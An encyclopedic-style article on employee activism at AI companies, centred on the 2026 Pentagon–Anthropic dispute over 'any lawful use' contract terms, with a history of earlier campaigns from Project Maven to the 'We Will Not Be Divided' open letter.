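# Employee activism at AI companies against government pressure on their work

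## What the US government demanded of AI companies in 2026

Employee activism at AI companies is collective pressure by the people who build AI systems over who may use them and for what. Staff write open letters and petitions, lobby their managers, file court briefs, resign, and sometimes try to unionise. Much of the activism of 2026 arose from one dispute. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted the leading AI developers to supply their models for any lawful use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions, and the government set out to cut it off from federal business. Employees at two of Anthropic's competitors, Google and OpenAI, then publicly supported it.

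### The memo of 9 January

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, sent the Pentagon's senior leadership a six-page plan for an "AI-first" military. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), deals mostly with speed. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting a model to reliably do what people intend.

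The trouble came from a paragraph near the end of Hegseth's memo, which said that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The deadline applied to Pentagon officials rather than the companies, but a company that wanted a new contract would have to accept the clause.

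AI developers commonly sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things the customer promises not to do with them. Under "any lawful use", that policy no longer applies, and the law is the only limit on the customer. For weapons, according to Defense One (2026), this means that a use of AI need only meet the same legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

### Two red lines

Anthropic was an unlikely opponent for the US government, because defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Scientific American described Claude as, until recently, the only large language model publicly known to run in the Pentagon's classified environment. There it ran on secret networks cut off from Anthropic, so the company could not see what officers asked it.

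Anthropic had already loosened its policy for these customers, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction, and Anthropic gave up all but two, its "red lines". One ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, meaning the bulk collection or analysis of data on residents without suspicion of anyone in particular. The other ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Both were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

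Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, later set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin found the tone of these talks respectful throughout. But according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), by mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers to accept "all lawful purposes", and a senior official was talking openly of dropping Anthropic, which had not agreed.

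### The ultimatum and the deals

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's worries "understandable", and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

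Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation in a post on X a little over an hour later.

Anthropic's competitors reached agreements with the Pentagon. Google's Gemini was the first of their models on GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed. In January, Hegseth announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would be added too. Classified work required separate agreements. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for it in the last week of February, a few days before Anthropic's deadline of 27 February. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the deadline, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. That same day, OpenAI said it had the same limits as Anthropic, according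 to NPR's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Google signed in late April. By June, the Pentagon was testing all three companies' models as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### What each measure does to a company

If the Pentagon had only cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, its mildest option, the company would have lost up to $200 million and kept the rest of its business.

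Hegseth never carried out the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. To use it against Anthropic, the Pentagon would have declared Claude essential to national security and placed an order on its own terms, and the company would have had to comply or face penalties. Because the act was never invoked, no court had to decide whether it applies to a supplier's usage restrictions. The threat was also hard to reconcile with the other one, since it treated Claude as indispensable to the armed forces while the other treated it as too dangerous for them to use. This inconsistency was one of Lin's reasons for doubting that officials really feared sabotage.

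Agencies obeyed Trump's ban within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury followed on the Monday. Trump gave departments that relied on Claude up to six months to stop using it, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Yet the order never took the usual legal form. The law firm Wiley noted in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* that the government had issued neither a formal exclusion order under the federal supply chain statute nor any government-wide instructions to carry out the president's post.

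The supply chain risk designation did the most damage. Congress created the power in 2010 because it feared tampering with military computer systems. The statute defines this risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He can then bar the company from contracts and subcontracts for systems used in intelligence, command or weapons. A contractor whose product for such a system uses Claude must therefore remove it or lose the work.

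The measures also made customers cautious, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. These are the company's own forecasts, made in a lawsuit, though the government did not rebut them.

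Hegseth's post had gone well beyond the statute. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have applied to the cloud companies that host Claude, since they also sell to the military. The two formal letters that Anthropic received on 4 March were much narrower than the post. Each was issued under a different statute, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 5 March, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation plainly covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

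On the same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, and extended the ban to all contracts with defence suppliers. Contractors had already begun to drop Claude. But the armed forces kept using it in the war with Iran. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, software that helps to pick and rank targets.

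### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's central argument was that in a democracy, Congress writes the limits on military force and elected leaders apply them. A company's terms of service, he argued, have no such standing, and the company can rewrite them whenever it likes. On this view, Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and the fate of the armed forces belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument in April. He said that the forces need full access to a model if it is part of sensitive military systems, and that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department.

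Another worry was dependence on the supplier. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a red line if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for one, which no commander wants to do in the middle of an operation. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude when talking to a software vendor. Thayer (2026) argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical tool leaves the military uncertain whether it can rely on the tool at all. Another reason was administrative convenience. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told NPR that contractors do not usually dictate how the Pentagon uses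 their products, because officials would otherwise have to negotiate use cases for every contract.

These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a saboteur. In his memorandum of 2 March, the main justification for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is on the Pentagon's networks, and the government stopped making that argument. By late March Michael was warning instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, so the only objection specific to Anthropic was that the government distrusted the company. Michael also did not behave as if he were dealing with a saboteur. On 4 March, a day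 after Hegseth signed the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

### Anthropic's case

Amodei conceded more than Hegseth's post suggested. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

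He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance was legal. He told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appeared to. Only the objection about reliability weakens as models improve. Anthropic also said that giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose, which is a harder reason to bargain over. Hegseth had a point here that the company was defending its values as well as reporting test results.

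Anthropic (2026) replied on 27 February that the government had historically reserved this designation for US adversaries and had never before publicly applied it to an American company. It called the move a dangerous precedent for any company that negotiates with the government.

### A customer with the powers of a state

The Pentagon and companies often disagree over terms, and the Pentagon usually responds by buying from another supplier. This time, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, it bypassed the ordinary procurement channels and invoked a rarely used security statute. Besides withholding its own money, as any customer can, the government could scare away the company's other customers, and it had threatened to compel the sale. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without findings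 or process.

This put employees at other AI companies in an awkward position. When Google staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, they opposed a contract that their own managers had chosen and could end the dispute by giving up. In 2026, an engineer at Google or OpenAI who objected to "any lawful use" was asking the company to risk the treatment Anthropic had just received, and was also opposing the customer that would impose it. An executive who needs to keep scarce researchers has much more reason to read their petition than an under secretary of defense does. Managers also gained a valid new argument for signing, since a refusal could now endanger business far outside the disputed contract.

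### Where relations stand in late 2026

Government officials have disagreed about Anthropic. In April, while the dispute was in court, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House staff. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA reportedly began using it. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made remarks about Anthropic that seemed to differ from the Pentagon's position. Michael responded within a day that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as a sign that the administration was not entirely aligned.

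The courts have also split, each ruling on a different statute. Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts. Even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and it has done so. In early October it told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System. According to the Korean journalist 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but Claude was built into so many systems that removal took longer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of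 War* still listed it as open in mid-November.

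## Earlier employee campaigns, from Project Maven to early 2026

By the time employees backed Anthropic in 2026, workers at technology companies had been protesting for eight years. Most of the earlier protesters did not want their software to go to armies, police forces or border agencies. Some researchers at AI laboratories objected instead to the technology itself, and wanted the freedom to warn the public if they thought their employer was building something dangerous. These campaigns overlapped little until the Pentagon's demand that AI companies allow any lawful use gave them a common grievance.

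### Project Maven

By 2017 the Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. That April Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to tackle the backlog with machine learning. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that the project's first task was to develop computer vision for footage from counter-insurgency and counter-terrorism operations. Google joined in September under an 18-month subcontract with ECS Federal, a Virginia firm. Google's software labelled buildings and other objects in drone images to help air force analysts identify targets.

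Google's executives told staff that the deal was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails gave its value as about $15 million, with a budget that might grow to $250 million, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected to earn $250 million every year. The company had also sought the security authorisations needed for other government work. The employees who saw Maven as the start of something bigger were therefore right, and Google stood to lose much more than the value of one contract.

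Few people at Google knew about Project Maven until Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it in March 2018. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which summarises a paper on corporate governance, workers leaked information to the press and signed an open letter after the reports appeared. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive (reprinted in IT-Online, 2018). They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed by early April, and more than 4,000, roughly one in twenty of Google's staff, by the start of June.

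Google replied that the contract was a test on unclassified images, and that the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, defended the deal at a company-wide meeting. A spokesman said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war': Google employees protest work for the Pentagon*. Yet signatures kept rising for two months after the company explained. Human review is a good answer to fears about autonomous weapons, but the signatories had objected more broadly to helping the military aim drone strikes at all.

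Management held a town hall in April with some of the employees who wrote the petition, but it did not ease tensions. About a dozen employees resigned. Some cited ethics and others the company's secrecy, and one told Gizmodo of being "less and less impressed" with how managers treated people's concerns. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* adds that Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference was also a factor in some of the resignations. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* describes a letter published by more than 90 academics, who called on Google to drop the project and support a treaty against autonomous weapons.

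The most costly protest may have come from a small group of Google engineers. To bid for sensitive government contracts, Google needed an "air gap", a physical separation between the machines that hold government data and all others. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes how the influential software engineers assigned to build it refused. Colleagues called them the Group of Nine. Without their work, Google would be at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft, which already dominated government cloud computing. Managers did not want to alienate the engineers or work around them.

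On 1 June 2018 Greene told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said the backlash had been bad for the company. This suggests that Google acted to protect its reputation, but it does not show whether the petition, the resignations, the engineers' refusal or the press harmed that reputation most.

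Greene also conceded less than the petition demanded. Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired in March 2019, rather than cancelling it. Another company then took over. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff in an email that this company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to The Intercept (2019). He added that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. The Pentagon continued the programme, which later grew into the Maven Smart System.

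### The AI Principles and other promises

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI Principles. The petitioners had asked for a promise never to build warfare technology, but Pichai promised only to stay out of weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". General-purpose models and cloud services do not have injury as their principal purpose, so this wording did not stop Google from selling them to the military. Pichai also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". For other technologies with a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".

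The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. The Group of Nine's refusal may have been one reason it lacked them.

Google's principles did not prevent another dispute with its employees. In August 2018 they learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google had been developing in secret. Two employees circulating another open letter complained that staff could not be the only safeguard and called the situation "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google cancelled Dragonfly too.

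Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. He has since defended the change, saying that Google needs to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. Under the principles that remained, management mostly weighs benefits against harms itself, case by case. The policy that employees won in 2018 did not require the company to get their consent, or anyone else's, before rewriting it.

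Google had reportedly made a firmer commitment to Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders when it bought the laboratory in 2014, promising never to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. Neither side published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how binding the promise was or whether it had an end date.

The other commitment is a public pledge against autonomous weapons, published in July 2018 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis, his co-founders and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed as individuals. The pledge has no means of enforcement, and it leaves open whether selling a general-purpose model to an army counts as support. But Google's 2025 revision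 did not change it, so employees trying to stop a Pentagon deal in 2026 could still quote it to the executives who had signed it.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's employees tried much the same methods as Google's and got much less. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, list three of their campaigns within eight months:

- In July 2018, two employees gave the chief executive, Satya Nadella, a petition to cancel a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. It had more than 300,000 signatures, about 500 of them from Microsoft staff.
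- In October 2018, an anonymous group published a letter asking the company not to bid for JEDI.
- In February 2019, some 290 employees called for an end to a $479 million contract to supply the army with augmented-reality headsets, which the army wanted in order to "increase lethality".

Microsoft went ahead each time. It won JEDI in 2019, though the Pentagon cancelled the contract two years later after a legal fight with Amazon. Nadella said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that people had elected to protect their freedom. Hegseth later made a similar argument against Anthropic, but in this case a supplier was making it to its own staff.

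About one in 450 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees signed the headset letter in 2019, which partly explains the difference. Microsoft was also an established defence supplier, whereas Google had mostly avoided military work and had recruited people who preferred that.

In June 2018, about 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to the police and to stop hosting Palantir, a data company that worked for ICE. For two years Amazon did neither. Then, in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. In May 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. Boag and colleagues count this as a success, but they trace it to four years of academic research on the software's errors and a campaign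 by civil rights groups. The employees' letter had cited findings by one of those groups, the American Civil Liberties Union. It is therefore hard to tell how much the employees contributed, and Amazon never met their demand about Palantir.

### Project Nimbus and immigration enforcement

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. That October employees of both companies published an anonymous letter in the Guardian asking them to withdraw. More than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that they feared Israel would use the services against Palestinians. The campaign grew more confrontational after the war in Gaza began. In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New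 York and California, and the company dismissed about 50 people.

Neither company gave up the contract. The Israeli finance ministry had said at the outset that the contract's terms prevented the suppliers from shutting off services under pressure from a boycott. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) lists such clauses among the reasons tech workers now win less often. Google could end the Maven dispute in 2018 by letting a contract lapse, but managers bound by this kind of clause may have no lawful way to give in to employees before the contract expires.

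Employees periodically protested their companies' work for immigration enforcement. In November 2019, 1,137 Google employees signed a letter, which also covered climate change, asking the company to stop working with anyone who enabled the surveillance or detention of refugees. Protest intensified in January 2026, when federal immigration officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Hundreds of Google employees petitioned the company to stop serving the agencies involved. Workers from several technology companies signed a joint letter asking their chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE and press the White House to withdraw its officers from US cities. Google replied that the agencies were using commercially available cloud services, and kept them as customers.

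### Warnings from the AI laboratories

Some technical staff had long based their objections on what they knew about a system's faults. In 1986, fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for his planned missile shield, known as Star Wars, was too error-prone to run responsibly. Their case rested on bugs and the difficulty of testing so large a program, not on their views of the arms race. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite the letter as an example of workers who claim a say because they understand a system better than outsiders do.

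Employees of modern AI laboratories first showed their collective strength in a dispute over OpenAI's leadership rather than government pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Of the company's 770 employees, 738 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

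No other campaign described here had the support of anything like 96 percent of the workforce. The revolt was also unusual because the signatories were defending their chief executive, and OpenAI's investors wanted the same outcome. Many of the employees also held equity whose value depended on the company surviving. The letter shows that an AI developer can hardly function without its researchers, but not that they would take the same risk to stop their employer from doing something profitable. The board they defeated had been set up to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, so some people worried about safety regarded its defeat as a loss.

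In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to share it, and use confidentiality agreements that keep staff quiet. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for protection from retaliation for employees who go public after other channels have failed.

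OpenAI had partly conceded the issue a few weeks earlier, when it released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it after a public row about its exit agreements. The letter did not lead to any joint commitment by the companies. It sought only a means to object later, not a halt to any product or contract. The whack-a-mole complaint at Google similarly sought some lasting protection rather than another victory over a single project.

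In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed an internal letter about reports that Google was selling AI and cloud services to armed forces, including Israel's. They said that military work conflicted with DeepMind's mission and with Google's AI Principles, which then still contained the pledge on weapons. They asked management to investigate the reports, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Time magazine reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

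By early 2026, some people were taking part in both kinds of campaign. In January, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, began trying to persuade Google to drop its customers in immigration enforcement. A month later, he was trying to stop the company from accepting the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's two red lines reflected both kinds of objection, so an engineer who had signed the Maven petition and a researcher who had never thought much about military contracts could both support them.

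### What scholars have found

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns and attributed the success of several to a shared professional culture and, above all, a shortage of skilled people. Companies had to listen to researchers they could not easily replace. Hassabis made the same point in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes: "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". A small British survey found that 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers.

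Belfield expected universities to train many more specialists, and he thought a larger workforce that no longer met at the same few conferences might be less united. He also expected companies to keep using non-disclosure agreements and warned that the subject would become more political. His paper explains the early victories persuasively, but it rests on a few prominent cases. Boag and colleagues criticised it on this point, saying that it could not yet explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

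Larger counts followed, most of them based on press reports. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives from 2010 to 2020 and catalogued more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry. Only 25 involved AI, and ten of those were protests against specific contracts. The other 15 included strikes by food delivery drivers in China and a lawsuit by British Uber drivers dismissed by an algorithm. Boag and colleagues examined 150 actions from the same archive, which has since grown. Half of the archive's entries on white-collar workers concerned ethics, compared with fewer than one in ten of those on blue-collar workers. Protests about a product's effects on other people thus come mainly from well-paid staff, who can more easily bear the risk.

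Workers with more bargaining power appear to get better results. *No Simple Fix* (2024), by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, compared recorded cases from 2008 to 2023 in which AI had harmed workers. Employers were more likely to fix the problem when the workers had scarce expertise or a strong position in the labour market. But these workers had been harmed themselves, and a company may respond differently when its staff object to harm that a paying customer does to strangers.

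Abdalla's study is the most useful for judging whether the early victories lasted. He searched nearly 12,000 US newspaper articles for actions by Google and Microsoft employees up to March 2025 and found 153. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Pay and conditions were the most common cause, at 28 percent, while opposition to war and support for Palestinians together made up 14 percent. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protest, such as petitions, each accounted for 22 percent of actions.

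Abdalla suggests that harsher treatment of protesters may explain the decline, but he acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest. He also asked a small group of current and former activists at the two companies to rank 37 types of action. The riskier they considered an action, the more effective they generally thought it was, with a correlation of 0.58. They ranked lawsuits near the bottom for impact. The rankings reflect the opinions of a few participants and do not measure results.

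None of these counts shows what the majority who stayed silent thought. In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals at US companies about Pentagon-funded work. Most were positive or neutral about it, and they were more willing to do it when a project had a humanitarian purpose. That fits the numbers at Google, where nineteen in twenty employees did not sign the Maven letter. But the survey took place before any developer faced a demand to drop all its restrictions, so it is poor evidence of what the same people would have said in 2026.

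Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found by regression analysis that employees who take part in social activism are more likely to begin organising over pay and conditions at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that campaigning over a product builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management. A company that defeats a petition may therefore face a union drive the following year.

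The table compares the main campaigns. Employees who won something usually had outside help: reporters and academics for Maven, a national protest movement at Amazon, and Microsoft and the investors at OpenAI. In 2026 the most powerful outsider, the US government, opposed the employees.

| Campaign | Target | Demand | Method and size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google | Cancel the drone contract; never build warfare technology | Letter with over 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations, engineers' refusal to work | Google let the contract expire and adopted AI Principles, then dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
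| Immigration contract, 2018 | Microsoft | Cancel work for ICE | Petition, about 500 staff among 300,000 signatories | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Facial recognition, 2018 | Amazon | Stop sales to police; stop hosting Palantir | Letter, about 500 staff | Amazon halted police use from 2020; it kept Palantir |
| Army headsets, 2019 | Microsoft | Cancel a $479 million contract | Letter, about 290 staff | Microsoft went ahead |
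| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Google and Amazon | Withdraw from the Israeli contract | Anonymous letter, about 400 staff; later sit-ins | Both companies kept the contract |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Reinstate Altman and resign | Threat to quit by 738 of 770 staff | Altman returned and most of the board left |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI developers | Let staff speak publicly about risks | Open letter, 13 current and former staff | No joint commitment |
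| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Google DeepMind | End military access to its technology | Internal letter, nearly 200 staff | No meaningful response by August 2024 |
| Immigration enforcement, early 2026 | Google and other companies | Stop serving immigration agencies | Petition and joint open letter, hundreds of staff | Google kept the agencies as customers |

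## The open letter signed across rival companies

On Thursday 26 February 2026, the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic was the following afternoon, and Google and OpenAI were still negotiating with the Pentagon. Staff at competing companies had campaigned together before, as Google and Amazon employees did over Project Nimbus, but this time they were also siding with the management of a third competitor, Anthropic.

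### A narrow request

The letter began with the threats to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to designate the company a supply chain risk, which the signatories called retaliation. They said the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI "to agree to what Anthropic has refused". They hoped the leaders of both companies would "put aside their differences and stand together", and continue to refuse permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Lee (2026) quoted most of the letter in Business Insider.

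The signatories asked only that the companies keep to Anthropic's two red lines. They did not ask Google to take Gemini off GenAI.mil, or ask either company to stay out of classified work. They left out immigration enforcement, and because they specified "domestic" surveillance, their demands did not cover surveillance of people abroad. The Maven petitioners of 2018 had gone further, wanting Google never to build warfare technology.

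The organisers had good reason to ask for so little, because people who disagreed about military work in general could all sign. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who was lobbying Google that winter, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) telling its executives that he did not mind the company working for lawful administrations of either party. Even Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, sympathised with Anthropic. He wrote that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully lethal autonomous weapon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

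Opponents of military AI thought the red lines were too modest. Nicole Van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 civil society groups, told Bloomberg that Anthropic's standards were "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". Her criticism also applies to the open letter, which copied those standards. Some Google employees evidently came to want stricter limits, since over 600 asked Pichai in April to refuse all classified work (Quartz, 2026).

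The phrase "continue to refuse" tactfully implied a firmness that neither company had yet shown in public. As the letter gathered its first signatures that day, Turner was posting to colleagues about reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to a classified deal. An executive could agree with such a letter without giving anything up, and within a day Altman did. He told OpenAI's staff on Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and told CNBC that he did not "personally think the Pentagon should be threatening DPA against these companies". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports both remarks.

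### Who could sign, and how

The original organisers described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company, political party or advocacy group. None of them worked for Google or OpenAI, so neither company could discipline them. Google had dismissed staff over the Nimbus sit-ins, and Turner understood that it disapproved of staff organising through its large internal channels. However, the organisers could not speak for employees in a meeting with management, and they had no standing organisation to continue the campaign after the deadline.

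The organisers invited both current and former employees of the two companies. They checked each signature before publishing it, and signatories could keep their names off the public list. About half did so, by Engadget's count. A parody called *We Will Be Divided*, supposedly by employees of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril, reproduces the layout of the page, including a sign-up form with three ways to prove employment:

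- sign in with a work account, which confirms the employer without an email;
- click a link sent to a work email address;
- for people who would rather not use a work address, supply a badge photo, a message on the encrypted app Signal, a colleague who has already signed, or some other evidence.

Verification matters more for a letter like this than for an ordinary petition. If a journalist had found invented names, executives could have dismissed all the signatories, and readers had no way to check the anonymous half. The most reliable methods run through the employer's own systems, where a cautious employee might expect to leave a trace. The last option avoids this but gives the organisers more work and weaker proof. In every case, anonymous signatories were hidden from the public but not from the organisers, who had to learn enough about each person to confirm their job, so signing required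 some trust in strangers.

### How many signed

More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). On Friday 27 February, Lee counted 223 signatures, 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI. Engadget then found over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. On Saturday 28 February, the list had 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

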